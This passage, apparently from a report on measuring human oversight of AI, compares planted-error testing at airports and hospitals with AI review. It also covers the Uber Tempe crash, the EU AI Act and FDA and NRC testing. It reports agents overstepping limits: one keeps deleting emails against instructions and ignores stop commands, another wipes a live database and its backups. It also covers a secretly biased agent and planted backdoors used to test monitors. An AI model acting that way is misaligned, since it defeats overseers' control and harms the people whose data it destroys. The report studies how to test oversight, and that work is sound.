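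Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. With 200 sessions in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would just include zero. With 2,000, it would run from about 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the grading model agreed with human graders. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of sessions in each group, these errors would make up most of the auto mode figure but only a third of the manual one.

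The arrangement that let more harm through in the experiment on 1,053 testers also did so in this comparison, which has the advantage of coming from real work. The comparison doesn't give either arrangement's hit rate, because Anthropic counted the harm that occurred but not the harm that users or the classifier prevented.

### Fictional threats in real bags

To measure a hit rate directly, someone has to know where the errors are. Airports arrange this with threat image projection, a feature of the X-ray machines that baggage screeners use. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags, usually 1–4%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image, because the bag could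 also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that screeners also see a message when they miss a fictional threat. The system records every hit and miss. At US airports, managers check the scores monthly and send low scorers for retraining, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

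Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues reported the largest test of these scores in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed. This gave an estimate of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

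Longer tests are more reliable. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 projected threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups of screeners. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. According to the formula, reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many threats as reaching 0.7.

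The number needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Average hit rates had increased, leaving less room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The airport's results also suggest that people may differ less than in the earlier examples of repeated trials, which used an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The airport's figures imply a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.025. At 0.02, giving 50 errors to each of 20 people would provide about 505 effective trials instead of 169. But people who review AI output probably differ more than screeners do, because airports train and certify screeners to a common standard and retrain those who do badly.

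A continuing programme can also test working conditions. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to 60 minutes. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. A developer could use planted commands in the same way to test whether long sessions make users careless.

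### Covert tests with real objects

Scores on fictional threats are useful only if they indicate how well screeners detect real ones. To check whether they do, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of them.

Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had just under 50% higher odds of catching a real item, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 72%. The average detection rate was 79%, so a screener who scored one standard deviation below average would catch about 72% of real items, and one who scored the same distance above would catch about 85%. The scores therefore predict real performance, but not precisely. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data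 set and none in another.

Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real objects. Threat image projection therefore has relative but not absolute validity. If a company planted errors in AI output, the hit rates might likewise show which teams do better but overstate how many real errors any team catches.

The choice of test matters even more. Using a fitted model, Buser and colleagues estimate that the hit rate for a gun at one checkpoint is 82% in the simplest covert tests, 61% in the middle group and 35% in the most complex. Some of this gap may be artificial, because staff reassessed each test's difficulty afterwards and may have rated missed items as harder. Still, a company could make its overseers look far better or worse by changing the mix of errors it plants.

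Staff may also find out about a test in advance. In 2015 an independent contractor repeated covert tests that local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff had been running at US airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. According to GAO's 2019 report *TSA Covert Testing*, the TSA partly blamed local difficulties in keeping its tests secret. It then told airports to use outside testers and vary the timing, and had headquarters teams repeat some tests to check the local results. GAO also found that some airports did not report required data on how well screeners identified prohibited items. An AI company that runs its own tests has similar reasons to let outsiders repeat some of them.

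### Planted errors in AI review

Few organisations have published tests like these on people who review AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Apollo Research, proposes hiding flaws, such as code with a secret way in for attackers, among the work of AI agents inside AI companies. The companies would report the share of flaws that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss, and independent or government assessors would examine those reports. US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Apollo has planted flaws in real agent sessions to test automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but as of November 2026 it knew of no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag.

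The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, as an optional check on whether their review is meaningful. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight machine-learning researchers, only four of whom had AI auditing assistants, spent up to an hour looking for errors in a corrupted paper written by an AI agent. With groups this small, the difference between them would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily miss a large benefit from the assistants.

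Apollo's report also cites a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway. A company could plant biased recommendations as well as faulty commands, but it would need a comparison group whose agent had no such instructions.

A company that wants to test its whole oversight system should plant errors in the agents' work before the automatic monitors see it. This would reveal little about the human reviewers, because few of the planted errors would reach them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week, and people review about 50. If the flagged records included 900 planted errors and the company picked records for human review at random, reviewers would see fewer than one on average. In practice, further AI filtering helps select those 50, so reviewers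 might see more, but probably too few to measure how often they catch them.

To test the reviewers, the company has to plant errors directly in their queue. At five a week, it would take 12 weeks to plant the 59 errors needed to support a hit rate above 95%, and the reviewers would have to catch every one. The company needs both tests, because good reviewers can't make up for monitors that send them the wrong cases.

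A planted command must never run, even if the overseer approves it. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by altering only the text of the prompt. A planted error in a medical report is riskier, because someone has to correct the report before a doctor acts on it. After learning about the test, the overseer should also review the original output, as baggage screeners do with the real bag.

Telling people whether a threat was planted can lead them to dismiss a real one. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional threat. A person overseeing an AI could likewise assume that a dangerous command is safe after objecting to it and learning that it wasn't planted.

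A test that ends when someone spots the error also doesn't measure how long it takes to stop the system. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. To measure that delay, a company would have to run some tests as drills that end only when staff have stopped a harmless agent.

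**Making them realistic.** Some projected threats look wrong because they seem to pass through a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. Threats at odd angles, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

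That effect is small, but it may not carry over to AI review. A planted command that refers to a file outside the project could be obvious to anyone who knows the project. A company could reduce this problem by basing planted errors on real incidents. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote copies of code. But such a log contains only errors that somebody noticed, so reviewers may catch errors taken from it more often than they catch errors in general.

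Planted cases can be kept rare in live work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the real cases at a hospital in Boston. They spread the planted cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each planted case had a fictitious name and number, and the researchers kept the results out of official records. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

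The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during normal work. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. The setting changed as well as the prevalence, but if anything the radiologists had less reason to be careful in the laboratory, because no patient depended on those readings. This suggests that a programme with too many planted errors will overstate how many errors people catch when errors are rare.

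Planting errors at a low rate makes testing slow. An overseer who reviews 200 actions a day would take about two years to see 100 planted errors at one per 1,000 actions. At the European airport's rate of 2.9%, it would take less than four weeks. Airports accept the higher rate partly because it keeps screeners alert. An AI company could do the same if it planned to plant errors permanently, since the extra alertness would then last. If it stopped after a month, the overseers' hit rate would probably fall.

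Test designers tend to repeat the kinds of error they already know rather than include unfamiliar ones. According to GAO, the TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used expedited screening lanes, but only one of the 30 covert test scenarios that TSA operations staff chose for the following year used those lanes. The staff relied mainly on professional judgment instead of formal risk assessments.

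Omissions are easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by removing information. The reviewers were AI systems, but people may also find it harder to notice missing information. A programme should therefore include agents that skip a safety check or leave a failed test out of a report, as well as agents that do something visibly wrong.

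A company also has to replace planted errors before overseers learn to recognize them. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and its hit rate still rose. When Apollo tested Anthropic's classifier, it kept a set of attacks hidden from Anthropic, so the company couldn't tune the classifier to them. A company could likewise keep some planted errors out of training and feedback.

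Tests of overseers should count false alarms as well as misses. Overseers who know that only misses count against them can improve their scores by rejecting more of everything. Projected threats can't reveal this strategy, and Buser and colleagues had no measure of false alarms because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by planting healthy cases too. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases during normal work and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference was not statistically significant.

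A company can use an AI agent's approval log to estimate its overseers' false-alarm rate, which is how often they reject harmless actions. If only one real action in 1,000 is harmful, the rejection rate on real actions is within about 0.1 percentage points of the false-alarm rate. The company could combine this estimate with the hit rate on planted errors to calculate the overseers' sensitivity, or how well they tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Some rejections will reflect a change of plan rather than suspicion, so overseers would need to record why they rejected an action.

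Judging staff on small monthly samples can be unfair, because a competent person can easily score badly by chance. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 projected threats per half-year, or about 58 a month. Suppose a company gave each overseer 58 planted errors a month and retrained anyone who caught fewer than 75% of them. An overseer who catches 80% of errors on average would have about a 17% chance of falling below the limit in any given month, and about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in six months.

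The company could instead judge individuals over longer periods and use monthly results only for whole teams. It should also tell overseers that the programme exists, as the airport did, without revealing which cases are planted. People who know that errors may be planted might be more careful. If the programme is permanent, this extra care is part of its value, but the results then apply only to workplaces that also run one.

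## Interviews, surveys and accident reports

Testing overseers with planted errors can show how often they miss something, but not what they were doing when they missed it. To find out, researchers interview people about their work and investigators reconstruct accidents. One well-documented accident can prove that an oversight arrangement can fail in a particular way, even if the overseer caught every planted error in testing.

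These sources can't provide a hit rate, because people seldom report the errors they catch. Suppose a database contains 50 cases in which an AI agent did harm under human supervision. It would look the same whether the overseers had stopped another 950 harmful actions, which would make their hit rate 95%, or had stopped none.

### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere hesitant to take part.

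Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. The researchers suggest small tasks finished too quickly to need watching. Correcting an agent midway was also difficult. One developer said a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it and start again.

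Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | The fault is small or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material | The developer can't recognise the fault |

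The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show the risk of relying on tests. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it because the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although two systems can easily fail on the same hard case.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can fully check. That may be right, but necessary shortcuts can still let serious errors through, and the interviews can't show how many errors get through or how common each shortcut is. If one developer in ten has a habit, a random sample of 17 has an 83% chance of including someone with it. A small study can therefore find common habits but can't reliably estimate how common they are, especially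 when the researchers recruit through professional contacts.

The researchers also argue that most experiments on oversight rely on "mostly artificial verification tasks" and so miss how people oversee AI in practice. This is a fair criticism of experiments that measure only whether someone spots a bad output. A developer who has already barred an agent from deleting files doesn't need to notice a delete command, so a low detection rate for such commands may understate how safe the whole arrangement is. But experiments can also overstate how well oversight works, because developers at work have deadlines and other projects. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action, so deciding in advance is not always better.

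Interviews can help a company decide what to test. If its developers rely on plans, it can plant an action that departs from an approved plan. If they rely on automatic tests, it can plant a fault that passes them.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software relied on the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency.

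| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
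| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software reclassified the pedestrian several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash within its braking limit, and by then it was too late to do so.

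The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had disabled an automatic check that might have worked and relied on the operator instead.

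The danger was visible in time, but the operator did not notice it until about one second before impact, too late to avoid the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which Uber had installed for recording unusual events. However, the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and streaming records showed that her phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Her interview alone might have led investigators to blame the tablet and recommend a better one.

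Before the crash, Uber had some evidence that its operators would cope. This operator had completed a three-week training programme, which required trainees to pass a written test and a driving test and included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award a few months before the crash. The closed course tested whether people could respond to a pedestrian when they were alert, but not whether they would still be watching the road after months of uneventful driving. The 73 trips didn't test this either, because an operator who never looks up can complete a trip safely if no emergency occurs.

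There was also evidence that operators might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers reviewed video from the cars' inward-facing cameras and found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. But it kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common violations were. The 18 could have come from 20 checks or from 2,000. The checks were also not random, because managers usually made them after someone had reported a possible violation.

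About five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber said the change let it run more cars and that the new tablet made recording events easier. Neither reason is evidence that one person would watch the road as well as two. Earlier research had found that people are worse at noticing automation failures when those failures are rare.

The cameras could have provided the missing evidence. On the fatal trip, the operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. A supervisor who watched a few minutes of that video would probably have noticed. Uber could have estimated how often its operators looked away by reviewing random samples of video from all of them, although a hit rate depends on more than attention to the road.

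The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Uber's car would have had two to four seconds to begin responding and would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB calculated the time available but did not measure how many attentive operators would have responded within it. In a later visibility test, a police officer saw a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and was looking for a pedestrian. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the car would brake.

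About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Nobody was in the way, and nobody would have investigated the lapse if the crash hadn't happened later. Investigators seldom examine lapses that end safely, so accident reports can't show how often a lapse leads to harm.

### Stop commands that did not work

The operator in Tempe noticed the danger too late, but in a 2026 incident the overseer saw what was happening and her first attempts to stop it failed. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort her e-mail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about the incident. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", and it began deleting messages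 anyway.

Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of these messages. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut down its processes. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete e-mails, while *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that she permanently lost more than 200.

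The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to free up memory, and lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. Whatever the cause, the problem did not appear in the test inbox. A company that relies on a stop command should therefore test it on a full-sized task, from the device the overseer will use.

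This incident became widely known partly because of who reported it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's post received close to 10 million views. A less prominent person who lost the same e-mails might have told only a few friends.

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in 695 incidents from two public databases, involving systems ranging from chatbots to agents that act largely by themselves. In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. In 60, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. An overseer who only watches would need to react within seconds to prevent that, so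 evidence that overseers are attentive would be of little use.

The counts can't show how common these failures are. Wang and colleagues warn that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in public records, and that even public incidents are easy to miss. When the researchers compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. If the databases had collected incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, leaving about 23 in neither. This rough estimate is probably too low, because both databases use media reports and tend to pick up the same stories.

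### Why public acceptance is not evidence

According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that oversight reduces risk. An online experiment from 2021 also suggests that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust.

The effect probably depends on the type of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people judge human and algorithmic decisions similarly when the task is mechanical, such as scheduling. They consider algorithms less fair for tasks such as hiring, so a human reviewer may reassure them more there. Attitudes also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey. Acceptance of an oversight arrangement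 could also change even if the arrangement works as well as before.

In-Mind suggests that a human's presence reassures people because they may assume that the person can correct mistakes, explain the decision, listen to an objection or take responsibility. Members of the public usually have no way to check these assumptions. Suppose two hospitals tell patients that a doctor reviews every AI treatment plan. In one, the doctors correct 60% of the errors, and in the other they approve everything. If patients know only that a doctor is involved, a survey would find the same level of acceptance at both.

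Treating acceptance as evidence of safety can also increase harm. If 10% of an AI system's treatment plans are wrong and 1,000 patients agree to use it, 100 receive a wrong plan. If another 500 agree because they are promised a doctor's review, but the doctor corrects nothing, 150 receive a wrong plan.

Public attitudes still matter when a hospital or government decides whether to use AI. People may reasonably want someone they can question or hold responsible, even if that person doesn't make the decisions more accurate. But an organisation that promises this should show that the overseer can explain decisions, hear objections and change the result, for example by tracking what happens to a sample of appeals. Surveys can show that patients want a doctor involved, but finding out whether the doctor catches errors requires checking the doctor's decisions.

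## What regulators and AI developers ask for now

Few laws require an organisation to check how many errors its overseers catch. According to Langer and colleagues, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require human involvement in some automated decisions, though in less specific terms than the EU's AI Act. The Act describes in some detail what an overseer needs, but sets no measure of how well the overseer must perform. US regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants, however, expect companies to test people.

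### Article 14

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

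Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and to aim to "prevent or minimise" harm. It sets no hit rate, false-alarm rate or comparator, and doesn't specify how much of the risk oversight has to remove. An arrangement could provide everything the article lists and still fail. For example, Anthropic's testers could read each command and reject it with a click, but they approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

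The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. A second person helps less if both find the same blurred photographs hard, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often both are wrong.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that they must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if it malfunctions. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A provider could include a measured hit rate in that assessment, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

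These requirements do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes these dates to the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the start from August 2026.

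The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a reviewer. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave it to later guidance to explain how to meet the requirements.

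### Proving a violation

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that printing a warning about automation bias in the manual should not be enough for a provider to comply, because the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard. They also point out that Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on providers, although deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty where they control the causes.

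Article 14 names overreliance as a danger but not the opposite error of rejecting good outputs, so its wording could also encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. If a provider displayed doubts about every output, overseers would reject more good outputs as well as more bad ones. In signal detection terms, this would change their criterion without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

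Enforcement would be difficult even if courts accepted that oversight has to be effective. One wrong approval can't prove automation bias, since an overseer with a 95% hit rate still misses one error in 20. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating the overseer's work as an experiment would usually cost too much for a court case, so courts would rely on experts who review the working conditions. An expert could check time stamps and find that someone approved each case within a second. But slow approvals wouldn't show that the oversight worked, because most people who missed a silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had run extra checks.

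The court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider calls its selections fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. Non-discrimination law doesn't follow the provider's formula, so an overseer who raises no objection may have missed something that is an error under the provider's standard but not under the law.

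### A European standard in draft

Much will depend on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

In February 2026, VDE still described a single standard, EN 18229-1, that would cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split these topics into separate parts. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2, and human oversight is now Part 3 (prEN 18229-3). DIN, Germany's standards body, published the Part 3 draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*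 (2026).

DIN's contents list for the draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. The draft has clauses on how much time people have to react, on overloaded overseers and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. These cover some of the ways oversight failed in Tempe and in the accidents with AI agents. Another clause covers limits to the residual risk when the deployer has to carry out the oversight.

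Another clause is called "Testing for automation bias", so the draft goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. The clause takes up less than a page, which is enough to require a test but leaves little room to specify how many people and errors the test needs, how rare the errors should be and what result counts as a pass.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn how the standards bodies make such choices. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

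### Forced errors and audits

Until the standards are ready, companies can use guides that aren't legally binding. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people accept them. In one example, an AI system managing an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The exercise tests both detection and correction, which many of the experiments on oversight did not.

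The provider would build the forced-error mode, and the deployer would use it before the system goes live and in later training. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a wrong dose in a live system could reach a patient. But doctors who know they are in a test may expect errors and look harder for them.

AESIA says only that a system "may" include a forced-error mode, and it sets no pass mark or number of errors. The guide lists 32 documents that could help a company demonstrate compliance. One is a manual describing the forced-error mode, but none records how overseers performed when it was used. A company could therefore produce all 32 documents without knowing what share of the errors its overseers catch.

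AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. Anthropic's experiment gives a reason for caution about this. A company that follows the recommendation for a system that takes many actions would need evidence that its overseers can keep up.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, asks for more evidence from real work. Its 2025 paper calls for regular external audits of how much people rely on the system, whether they have enough time and whether their employer encourages them to disagree with it. The paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't establish whether the officers were careless.

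For offices that make too many decisions to review each one, the EDPS describes checking a sample, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It warns that this finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection from it. The EDPS also suggests using simulated anomalies and fictional threats like those used at airports, to keep overseers alert and to collect data on their attention. Its paper ends by calling for standard measures of how well oversight performs, but doesn't propose any values for them.

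### Evidence before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the human overseers.

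Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Later evidence supports Green's demand for proof more than it supports a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The judges in Wisconsin made better decisions than they would have by following the recommendations automatically, and physicians corrected 53% to 85% of wrong computer readings of heart traces. Results this uneven are a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it. Green's second step, public approval, doesn't depend on how many errors overseers catch. A government could know that number exactly and still have no good reason to score people's risk of committing a crime.

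Langer and colleagues compare checklists with tests of overseers' performance. They warn that without testable standards, a company could defend almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

Testing human oversight requires people who can design and interpret the studies, and small companies rarely employ them. A result from one setting may not apply in another, because a person watching a self-driving car needs to stay vigilant for hours, while a person reviewing loan applications needs to judge what is fair. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the AI system gets an update or new staff join.

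This kind of testing takes work, but not always a lot. The simulator test described earlier, in which 60 overseers each review 1,000 actions, would take about 167 hours in total, or roughly a month's work for one person. Designing realistic errors and analysing the results would take more time. A hospital group could easily run such a test for a system that reads thousands of scans, but a company with three overseers couldn't find enough people.

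Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with testing, for instance by testing only when the checklist result is unclear. That would save money, but a clear result can still be wrong. Uber's safety driver had completed her training, passed her tests and had a working brake, so she would probably have passed a checklist.

### How US regulators test medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to watch people use a medical device before it goes on sale if mistakes in using it could cause serious harm. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. Representative users then perform all of these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions,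 usually in a simulation.

The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients will operate an infusion pump, for example, the manufacturer needs at least 30 participants, because nurses' success is weak evidence of how patients will manage at home.

The FDA sets no pass mark. The manufacturer examines each mistake and near miss, interviews participants about what went wrong, and decides whether a design change would reduce the risk. It must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A test in which 14 of 15 participants succeeded could still fail if the fifteenth gave a fatal dose because two buttons looked alike.

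The number 15 comes from research on finding design problems, not on measuring how often people succeed. The guidance cites a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew random groups from them. Groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the problems that all 60 had found, and no group found less than 90%. The percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 encountered.

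A group of 15 people is much less likely to reveal a rare problem than a common one. If a design fault affects 20% of users, the chance that at least one of the 15 encounters it is 96%. The chance falls to 54% for a fault that affects 5% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%.

Suppose a manufacturer used this method to test oversight by giving 15 radiologists one wrong AI report each. If all 15 caught the error, the manufacturer could be 95% confident only that radiologists catch more than 82% of such errors. To show with the same confidence that they catch more than 95%, it would need 59 radiologists, all of whom caught the error. The small test would still expose very poor oversight. If radiologists caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about 13 of the 15 would miss theirs, and the interviews might reveal why.

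The method works best for problems that appear in a short session. It can reveal that a warning is hard to read, but not that people stop reading it after three months. It also doesn't require a false-alarm rate, so a manufacturer that adapted it to oversight would have to add error-free reports to the test to measure one.

### How they test nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to testing a whole oversight arrangement. Its staff review control room designs under NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012). One stage, integrated system validation, tests the equipment, procedures and operators together. In a realistic simulator, crews work through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures, including failures of the controls and displays they rely on.

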